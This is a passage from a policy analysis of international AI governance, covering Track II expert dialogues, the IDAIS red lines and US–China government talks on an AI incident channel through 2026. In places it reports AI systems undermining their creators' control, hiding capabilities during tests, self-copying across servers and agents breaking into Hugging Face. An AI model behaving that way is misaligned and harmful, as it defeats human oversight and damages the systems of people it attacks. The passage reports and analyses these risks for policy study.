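India's policies combine all three arguments. The government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, to be run through a network of Indian universities and other organisations. In its AI governance guidelines, published that November, it prefers innovation to caution when other things are equal. The guidelines also call for a national database of AI incidents and a risk assessment framework based on evidence of harm in India, and they list loss of control among the risks. The government strongly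 favours access, but its policy also covers frontier risks as one concern among several.

### Does access diplomacy displace safety or spread it?

The argument that WAICO displaces safety work is based on its priorities. Governments can now get help with AI from WAICO, which has announced no testing programme and promises to avoid unnecessary restrictions, so they may see less reason to join a more demanding group. WAICO meetings would also take up the time of small countries' few AI specialists.

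WAICO's membership gives some support to the opposite view. Official statements and news reports name 24 of the founding members, and only three of these, Brazil, China and Indonesia, were at the first summit, at Bletchley. WAICO could therefore bring safety standards to governments that were not there, including Russia, Pakistan and Vietnam, without asking them to accept the leadership of Washington or London, which some of them would refuse.

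None of those 24 countries belongs to the institutes' testing network either, so there is no sign that WAICO has drawn members away from it. More plausibly, countries that might have joined the network later, such as Brazil or Indonesia, now might not, although the WAICO agreement, as officials describe it, does not prevent a country from joining both.

So far, there is better evidence that access diplomacy spreads the language of safety than that it spreads safety work. Signing an agreement that calls for "safe" AI commits a government to very little. The first training courses and technical standards will be a better test of whether the work spreads too, especially if Shanghai AI Laboratory helps to write them. A course in which engineers from Togo and Tanzania run the laboratory's deception tests themselves would be both access and safety work.

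## What have unofficial expert dialogues achieved?

Chinese and Western experts have been meeting without their governments to discuss AI, and they have agreed on safety measures far more specific than those in most summit declarations. There is much less evidence that governments have acted on these measures.

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials, and Track I talks are negotiations between governments. Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to a September 2026 article by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

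### How the talks work

Because organisers choose whom to invite, some dialogues consist mainly of computer scientists and others of trade experts, executives and former diplomats. At a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026, people from Chinese government agencies met Americans from groups such as the Asia Society. The agenda covered trade as well as AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

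Charitable foundations fund some of these dialogues. The Packard Foundation's grants page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for one series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Grants of this size can pay for meetings and staff, but not for joint experiments on the largest models.

The discussions are usually off the record, which lets participants try out ideas that their governments have not approved. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in one of the dialogues, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what the experts come up with. This deniability also makes the dialogues' influence hard to trace, because an official who adopts an idea doesn't have to say where it came from.

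Participants in confidential dialogues can still tell each other too much. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, worry that participants might explain how to build more dangerous systems or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. They might do this deliberately to build trust, or by accident, for example while discussing which kinds of research companies are funding. Guest and Williams recommend safer subjects, such as lessons from outside audits, ways to notice when a system behaves abnormally, and tests for abilities that would help a model evade oversight. Bucknall and colleagues later reached similar conclusions about protocols.

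Ideas from these dialogues reach governments mainly through the participants, who brief officials after a meeting. Some participants also advise governments or used to work for one. Organisers also publish statements shortly before official meetings. Edelman argues that serving officials need this help because they have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or long studies of every question.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

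The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) cover only safety. Four computer scientists started them: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants have published a statement after each of the five meetings so far.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The scientists' statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), mainly called for governments to be able to see what developers were doing. Developers would have to register models above a certain capability level, submit to independent audits, and tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave. If a system crossed a "red line", its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately, which nobody could do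 once a model's weights were public. The scientists also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and defined the red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
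- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The signatories wanted to enforce these lines through trade. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. This is a form of issue linkage, with market access as the reward for compliance. Some of the lines would be hard to audit, though. Developers now use AI to automate much of their own safety work, as Casper and Mindermann point out, so it is unclear how much human assistance a system would need to comply with the first line.

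IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, proposed that national safety authorities agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires". Developers of models above certain thresholds would have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Governments and philanthropists would fund research on ways to verify AI safety claims. The signatories also called on states to keep safety research separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

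At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", as quoted by IDAIS. They called for safety testing before and after release, red lines that countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about that week's events in Shanghai, notes that much of this repeated earlier statements. Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

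The London meeting in April 2026 was mainly about people misusing AI. The scientists predicted that terrorists, criminals and even individuals with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities within a year that only states had possessed. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints their statement, which is the most detailed of the five. They asked for:

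- capability thresholds, written into "a legal compact", that would trigger testing and possibly delay a model's release;
- early access for trusted defenders, so that they can fix software flaws before attackers get the model;
- identity checks on users of the models that are best at cyberattacks;
- the removal of dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of models with open weights;
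- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules.

The scientists acknowledged that filtering training data would only slow the spread of dangerous knowledge. They mentioned loss of control as a later risk. That summer, however, Hugging Face suffered a break-in that no human attacker had ordered. This was closer to the danger the scientists had emphasised in Shanghai.

The scientists have always treated access as at least partly compatible with safety. At Ditchley Park they called capacity-building a key to managing AI's risks, and in Beijing they asked for broad access to its benefits. In London they wanted governments to focus particularly on regions with weak biosecurity. But the London measures would also restrict access, since researchers without an approved institution might be unable to use the best biological models. The London statement would be easier to defend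 in developing countries if it explained who would approve their institutions.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus covers research priorities rather than rules. Singapore's government organised the meetings that produced it, in April 2025 and May 2026, and government staff took part. This makes it closer to Track 1.5 than IDAIS is. Contributors to the 2026 edition included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all acting as individuals. Casper and Mindermann stress that the result is "not a policy document", which probably made it easier for them to sign.

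The agenda is specific about technical problems. For open-weight models, the contributors want methods for removing dangerous knowledge that later training cannot easily restore, and tests in which researchers deliberately retrain a model to cause harm. They also want evaluations that still work when a model detects it is being tested and hides what it can do. In 2026 they added society's ability to withstand AI failures as a fourth main area of research, because a rise in incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

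A companion report on AI agents collects safety practices from developers and organises them under ten principles, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. Competing companies from rival countries therefore shared some information about their practices, though presumably no trade secrets.

The Singapore Consensus provides less independent support for the IDAIS statements than it might seem to, because many of the same people took part in both. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the Singapore Consensus steering committee. The May 2026 meeting took place a month after the one in London, and both groups recommended filtering training data and screening DNA orders.

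### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants focus mostly on preventing AI from causing a conflict that neither the United States nor China wants. Edelman says the talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust, which helps explain how they have survived seven years of bad relations.

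Brookings claims that Track II dialogues are important in shaping policy discussions, and that this one has explored issues before governments had settled positions on them. Edelman and Ryan Hass, another former official in the dialogue, more modestly describe it as a place to test ideas that governments may take up or ignore. Hass says progress comes in jumps, separated by meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Neither credits the dialogue with any particular policy. Both know from experience what officials find useful, but they have an interest in defending a format they have worked on for years.

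The dialogue may have been more successful at finding a subject that both governments are willing to discuss. Edelman reports that American and Chinese participants both fear that terrorists and other non-state actors will use AI for biological or cyber attacks. The London scientists chose the same subject. So did American and Chinese biosecurity experts at a Track II meeting in Beijing in November 2025, after which NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement. The subject appeals to rivals because they can discuss it without accusing each other.

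### Chips and AI in one text

The US–China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy covers access and safety together. At its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, former officials, academics and industry experts agreed on a text covering semiconductors, AI and wireless networks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published it as *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

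On chips, the participants recommended replacing broad restrictions with permits for uses that do not affect national security. A joint technical group would clarify the licensing rules and create a way for companies to get off the control lists. On AI, four of the six recommendations concern safety or security:

- Neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
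- The two countries should support the global AI summits and promote red lines for AI, including through the UN.
- They should begin talks on AI safety with a focus on compatible methods of evaluation.
- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control.

Safety evidently stayed on the agenda alongside chips, and the participants did not make either subject depend on the other. Even after days of discussing export controls, they asked that the loss-of-control dialogue be "not subject to bilateral pressures", much as the scientists in Venice had wanted safety research kept apart from strategic competition.

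This is only weak evidence about what would happen in official negotiations. Track II participants cannot grant an export licence or promise to test a model, so they have nothing to withhold from each other. Officials can withhold such things, so they would have more reason to use one subject as leverage on the other.

The safety-only talks have produced more specific safety language. The London scientists named the measures developers should take and the models those measures should cover, while the Digital Economy group mostly recommended further talks. It did not define its red lines or suggest what a compatible evaluation would measure. But the groups also differ in membership. The Chinese delegation to the Digital Economy dialogue included the executive secretary of the semiconductor industry association and the dean of a school of integrated circuits, whereas computer scientists lead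 IDAIS. A safety-only meeting of semiconductor executives might have been just as vague.

The Digital Economy text is more useful to negotiators on one point. It treats compatible evaluation methods as a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards, because *anquan* is ambiguous. Two governments could compare test results without first agreeing on what "safety" means.

### Did any of these proposals reach governments?

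Most claims about the dialogues' influence come from their organisers. In FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang claims that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as references when making policy. Some of the general literature also comes from people close to the talks. Fynn Heide, who now heads the forum that organises IDAIS, co-wrote an early guide to running such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023).

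The best evidence of influence would be a government draft that changed after a briefing, or an official's account of where a phrase came from. Without either, it helps to look for a proposal that the experts and few others were making before it appeared in an official text.

Red lines seem promising by this standard. The scientists called for them in October 2023 and defined them in March 2024. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul mentioned several of the same dangers when they planned their risk thresholds. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* states that the Ditchley and Beijing statements "informed" later official negotiations, though that could mean that they supplied the wording, that they were only background reading, or something in between.

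This account has two problems. First, China did not sign in Seoul, even though the scientists had presented their red lines in person to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Second, the governments that did sign had other sources for the idea, including AI companies' own risk thresholds and the scientific report that Bengio was leading for the summits. Bengio may well have carried ideas from one group to the other, but it is impossible to isolate the dialogue's contribution. In any case, the thresholds had disappeared from the summit texts by the Paris summit.

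The Venice dialogue also appears to have influenced a Chinese laboratory's safety framework, but the influence may have run the other way. In Venice, the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds to show that a model was getting close to a red line. Ten months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework of yellow and red lines, and two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement. But Concordia AI reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already suggested yellow and red lines at a conference in July 2024, two months before Venice. The researchers could just as easily have taken the idea to Venice as brought it home. It would still be useful if Western scientists had learned from Chinese safety work, but it would not show that the dialogue had changed Chinese practice.

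Mutual recognition is the clearest point of resemblance between the dialogues and a Chinese official text. The Venice signatories wanted states to recognise each other's safety frameworks, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for platforms for mutually recognised safety testing. The Venice statement could have influenced the plan, since it came out long enough beforehand and one of its signatories was Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. But mutual recognition is a common idea in trade and product standards, so Chinese officials could have arrived at it independently.

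The new IDAIS statement also came too late to have shaped much of that plan. IDAIS scientists met senior Chinese officials in Shanghai, but their meeting ended on 25 July and the conference that released the plan opened the next day. The drafters must have finished nearly all of their work before they could see the statement. They also had other scientists to listen to. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese AI researcher who had signed none of the IDAIS statements, had briefed the Politburo that April, and he warned at the conference that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control.

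Of the scientists' proposals, the call for AI developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety would have been the easiest to trace. Few others were asking for this, so a government that adopted the figure would almost certainly have taken it from the scientists or their allies. None of the four summit declarations contains it, and in Venice the scientists themselves replaced it with a request for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

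Dialogues can also help bring about official talks without supplying their content. The Digital Economy participants asked for their work to be formally linked to government negotiations in 2026, and the two governments began a dialogue on AI that September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). But the two presidents had decided to hold those talks, and the growing number of AI incidents gave them an obvious reason to do so.

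### Objections to the dialogues

One complaint is that the participants select themselves. People who think that cooperation on AI safety is hopeless, or that AI is not very dangerous, are unlikely to spend three days drafting a joint statement. Agreement among those who attend may therefore be weak evidence of what governments would accept.

Kimmel found some evidence for this objection by asking two groups to rate twelve possible topics for official US–China talks. One group was seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and the other was six people who took part in Track II or other AI safety work. Both groups thought the topics were valuable, but the former officials considered only two more likely than not to lead to a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.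 Kimmel recruited most of the thirteen people through professional contacts, so the exact ratings mean little, but the gap between the groups is what we would expect if the objection were right.

The membership is also geographically narrow. Nearly all the signatories IDAIS lists with an institution for its first four statements work in North America, Europe, China or Singapore. This leaves governments that put access first with few participants to argue for it. The Singapore meetings were somewhat broader, with contributors from India's IT ministry and the UN Development Programme.

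Edelman replies that Track II participants are not supposed to represent their governments. Their job is to suggest ideas that busy officials would not have thought of, and officials can reject the bad ones. This defends the meetings well but is less helpful to anyone who cites a joint statement as proof that the United States and China are close to an agreement.

Critics also doubt, with good reason, that the Chinese participants are independent. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner in the 2025 IDAIS meeting, and two signatories worked for the government-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Such participants might avoid saying anything that would displease the Chinese government, or use the talks to find out what Americans know.

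Supporters of the dialogues can answer that a completely independent Chinese expert would be less useful, because the government might not listen. Edelman considers it significant to hear from Beijing that technology is moving too fast for even the Chinese government to keep up. Some Western participants also have their own interests. The signatories in Shanghai included a researcher at Anthropic and an adviser to xAI, both American AI developers. The risk of manipulation remains, so there is reason to choose subjects on which participants' claims can be checked.

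The third objection is that governments can easily agree on words without acting on them. Kimmel notes that both governments may have reasons to talk without doing anything, such as appearing responsible or delaying binding rules. Even a formal promise may not last. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, but neither trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended, and the agreement soon failed. Guest and Williams also mention complaints by American policymakers that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue.

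Kimmel accepts much of this criticism but thinks cooperation is still worthwhile where a danger affects both countries, and would begin with inexpensive exchanges of information about incidents. Dong, who works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side of the dialogue with Brookings, argues instead in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that trust should rest on mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile. Scientists from several countries could work out what evidence developers should have to provide, and how outsiders could check it without seeing the model's weights or any trade secrets.

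## Why did US–China government talks on AI stall in 2024 and resume in 2026?

American and Chinese experts have kept talking about AI for years, but their governments held one round of talks in 2024 and then none for about two years. In 2024, the Chinese side wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. When talks resumed in 2026, the American side refused to discuss those controls, but China still agreed to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents.

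### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who were there to get export controls lifted. Singer offers no evidence for this motive, but it is consistent with the initiative Xi Jinping had announced seven months earlier, which opposed technological barriers.

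Asia Society, by contrast, says that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and that the meeting badly lacked technical expertise. Both accounts could be partly right if the American officials brought technical advisers who had no authority over frontier models. The accounts disagree less about the Chinese side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, and neither account mentions any Chinese technical experts.

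In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits it to the Geneva talks, but Singer thinks those talks made no meaningful progress. The presidents' staff could have reached the same wording without Geneva, since it didn't require either country to reveal a test, sell a chip or change a weapon.

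The Lima understanding also leaves many risks unaddressed. For example, a human could make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted in the newsletter, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun would rather the two countries work out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and then bring in other nuclear powers.

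No second round followed Geneva. Asia Society argues that the channel did not survive the change of government in Washington mainly because it depended on diplomats and White House staff rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. That may explain why nobody revived it in 2025, when Trump also escalated a trade war with China. But the change of government cannot explain why there was no second round in the eight months after Geneva when Biden was still in office. The mismatch between the two delegations is a better explanation for that period.

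### The restart in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish a government dialogue on AI. According to the newsletter, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. Some weeks later, Asia Society noted that the US government had still not issued its own statement about the dialogue.

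By then both governments had new reasons to worry. The day before the presidents met, Singer pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Chinese models would probably be able to do the same soon. Bessent had already warned American banks to prepare for large-scale attacks using AI.

Chinese experts had been suggesting topics for the talks. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, dismissed a "sweeping cooperation framework" as unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. One of Xiao's concerns was that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

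Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured incident reporting and early warning, provided that the exchange was mutual and China was not "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. Cai added that governments should not use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and that a few technological powers should not exclude other countries from governing AI. These are access concerns, but Cai treated them as limits on what a safety agreement could do, and American negotiators can accept such limits much more easily than a demand for chips.

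### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after 18. Shortly before they began, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that the Americans wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 20 September meeting at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, where Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject China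 had most consistently wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad", and Chinese officials did not say publicly whether they accepted the proposal.

They accepted within a week. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the next day Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Xinhua did not explain what "benefits" meant, but the word could let Chinese officials raise access later.

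AI was a small part of the visit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the presidents also extended their trade truce by two months and promised to keep working on cutting tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods. The two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. China therefore had plenty to gain from a successful visit, even without a concession on chips.

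The presidents disagreed more about whether to restrict AI. On the morning of their White House meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). At the meeting, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The White House announced that they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), although Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

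### A safety dialogue inside trade talks

China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks were one item in the eighth round of trade consultations.

Asia Society had predicted that each government's choice of where to house the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. China's choice may mean that it regards AI mainly as an economic matter, but a simpler explanation is that Bessent already led the trade negotiations for the United States and He Lifeng was his usual counterpart.

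The Americans kept chips out of the AI talks, but the same four officials also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, the minerals that manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too, even though nobody had formally linked the two.

On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry whether China was changing its position on AI governance, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The reporter said that China had long argued for a broad, multilateral approach, while the United States preferred one limited to safety and to alerts between particular parties, and that the new arrangement looked closer to the American approach. Guo did not dispute this description, and replied that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance and was also willing to keep talking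 to the United States through the AI dialogue.

This suggests that China pursues access and safety in different forums. It promotes access at the UN and through the World AI Cooperation Organization, where most other members want the same thing, and discusses safety with the United States, which refuses to discuss chips. If so, having other forums for its access agenda may have made the narrow talks easier for China to accept, because its diplomats could take part without abandoning that agenda.

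### How would the incident channel work?

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. Neither government had explained publicly who would run the warning channel or how the recipient would respond to an alert. In 1986, governments took on a similar duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents, but the AI channel is much less developed.

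The threshold for reporting incidents matters most. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the victim was not Chinese, and American officials could reasonably have decided that the break-in was not a national security event. But a Chinese developer about to test its own agents could have learned a lot from a warning about it. A threshold high enough to keep reports rare and serious would also exclude many accidents that other developers could learn from.

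A low threshold would require American companies to tell their government about more failures. Knowing that some of the details would go to Beijing, they might look for fewer failures. One solution would be to use the channel only for emergencies and let technical experts exchange reports of lesser incidents later.

Speed also depends on who receives the warning. A trade official who does not know which engineers to call can do little with an alert that an agent is copying itself across foreign servers. If the two governments staff the channel with people who can act on a warning, it will be their first technical cooperation on AI safety that involves sharing information rather than only issuing a joint statement.

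### Shenzhen and the November round

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging the same day, telling reporters that conversations had taken place "at a technical level", "but we don't have anything to announce on it". IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) also quotes him describing the talks as a work in progress.

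On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

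Chinese officials also objected that week to an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticized exclusive circles and called AI the common wealth of humanity, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the presidents' meeting, Mao said only that the two governments were in contact about the meeting.

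The meeting went ahead and lasted about an hour. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both presidents thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day, he promised not to allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also relays the interview.

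Bessent gave the most specific result a day later, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent also described the agreement as covering any military decision that AI makes, a much broader promise. Xinhua does not mention military AI in its report of the meeting. Until the governments publish a text, it is hard to know what China agreed to.

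It is unclear whether the separate November round of the AI dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes still described it as upcoming, and neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention it. The technical conversations that Rubio mentioned could have been the round itself or preparations for it. If the round did take place, neither government announced any results from it in Shenzhen.

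### Why did the talks resume?

The escapes and intrusions by AI agents in the summer of 2026 came too late to explain the restart, since Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in mid-May, before the Hugging Face break-in. But the incidents may have changed its agenda. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September, the main American proposal was an alert system, and the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as relayed by Stanciuc, reported that the Americans also planned to raise the misuse of AI agents. Xiao had already suggested communicating about incidents in May, so the summer's events did not create the idea, but they probably prompted busy ministers to take it up.

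The growing ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks fits the timing better. In the week of the Beijing summit, both Singer and researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Beijing think tank, cited Claude Mythos as a reason to talk. Neither government had seen a model like it when they met in Geneva. China had also done more safety work since then, so its delegation in 2026 could discuss the subject that the Americans had brought to Geneva. Singer notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to Anthropic's.

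The trade truce explains how the governments were able to meet. It brought Bessent and He Lifeng together regularly and led to three meetings between the two presidents in seven months. Asia Society describes the AI dialogue as an outgrowth of the trade negotiations. But tariff negotiators do not have to discuss AI, so the truce cannot explain why they did. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the tariffs then return and the AI talks continue, that would suggest the truce mattered less than it seems to.

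Narrower demands probably also helped the talks resume. A government gives up little by promising to warn of a serious incident, especially when it can decide for itself what is serious. The detailed discussion of extreme risks that the Americans wanted in 2024 would have required China to send different people and reveal more about its models. But a demand narrow enough for both sides to accept within a week may not change what either of them does.

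The separation of safety from chips is harder to assess as a cause, because the American position was much the same in both years. Singer writes that the United States rejected a trade of chips for safety in 2024, and urges it to do so again. China's response did change. In Geneva in 2024, its delegation pressed for an end to the chip controls and the talks stalled. In New York in 2026, it kept negotiating after Greer ruled the subject out.

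Several things could explain this change. China may want American chips less than it did. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence, because China is building its own chip industry. But Bessent has an interest in making the controls look painless, and Chinese officials still object to them. China was also getting other things from the relationship in 2026, including tariff cuts. It may also have become more worried about AI, in which case it no longer needed concessions in return for discussing safety.

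Three days after the Commerce Department announced the new chip rule, Xi asked for more communication about AI safety. This is some evidence that China's participation no longer depended on access to chips, since he might otherwise have cancelled the Shenzhen meeting or left AI out of it. But Xi had strong reasons to meet Trump anyway, because tariffs and Taiwan were also on the agenda. China could also have protested quietly by delaying the technical round, which nobody outside would have noticed. The rule is unlikely to fully explain the slow progress, since Rubio had nothing to announce six days before the Commerce Department acted.

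More capable models seem to have given both governments a reason to talk, and the truce gave them the opportunity. Excluding chips then kept the New York meeting from repeating the argument in Geneva. This is some evidence that demands for access can block safety talks between rivals, but it is limited because there have been only two attempts and almost everything else changed between them, including the American president.

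### Obstacles inside the two governments

Even if both presidents want results, their officials may be unable to deliver them, because the people who know how to test advanced models are rarely the ones with the power to make decisions about them. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", and its description of the main institutions shows how widely expertise and authority are scattered among them.

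| Institution | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Leads the talks; has the president's trust | A large staff; a history of work on AI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The government's largest pool of model testers | Any control over whether a company releases a model |
| US Department of Energy | Classified tests of nuclear risks from Anthropic's models since 2024 | A general role in AI policy |
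| China's Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international AI talks | Technical staff; the rank to direct other ministries |
| China's Commerce Ministry | Export controls and other trade tools | Authority over military and security agencies |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links to China's leading safety researchers | Formal authority; tests of its own, although some members run them |

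In April 2026, the White House pushed out the American testing centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had previously worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. According to Asia Society, American officials, including the centre's own, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers. As a result, the centre's staff and Chinese safety researchers, the two groups best able to compare testing methods, barely know each other, though some have met at unofficial dialogues.

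These problems may explain the long wait between the Beijing summit and the New York talks, and why the incident channel still had no announced staff or threshold two months after Bessent proposed it. Asia Society expected the process to take at least one to two years. It predicted a flexible arrangement that might include contact between technical experts, political oversight, and a few limited measures on risks both governments already recognise. It did not claim better organisation would be enough, since distrust and competition would remain.

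Chemical, biological and nuclear risks might be the easiest subject for technical exchange to start with, because neither country wants other states or groups to gain those capabilities. Cyberattacks are a more sensitive subject, since the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and copying its models. The United States still made cyberattacks and incidents its priority in September, perhaps because these dangers had just become visible.

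Finally, the two sides could misunderstand each other over the word "access". Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. As Asia Society observes, people in Washington can easily take this for an attempt to obtain American technology, and a sincere request from a safety tester would look much like an insincere one. Exchanging testing practices, as Bessent described, avoids this problem, provided each country tests its own models.

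## How did the nuclear bargain join peaceful use to nonproliferation?

In the 1950s and 1960s, American negotiators put access and safety into the same agreements on nuclear technology. Under this peaceful-use bargain, countries received civilian technology in exchange for pledges not to build weapons. Governments have argued ever since over the bargain and over how much money should go to peaceful use and how much to nonproliferation. By contrast, American negotiators kept chips out of their 2026 talks with China on AI safety.

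### From Atoms for Peace to the IAEA

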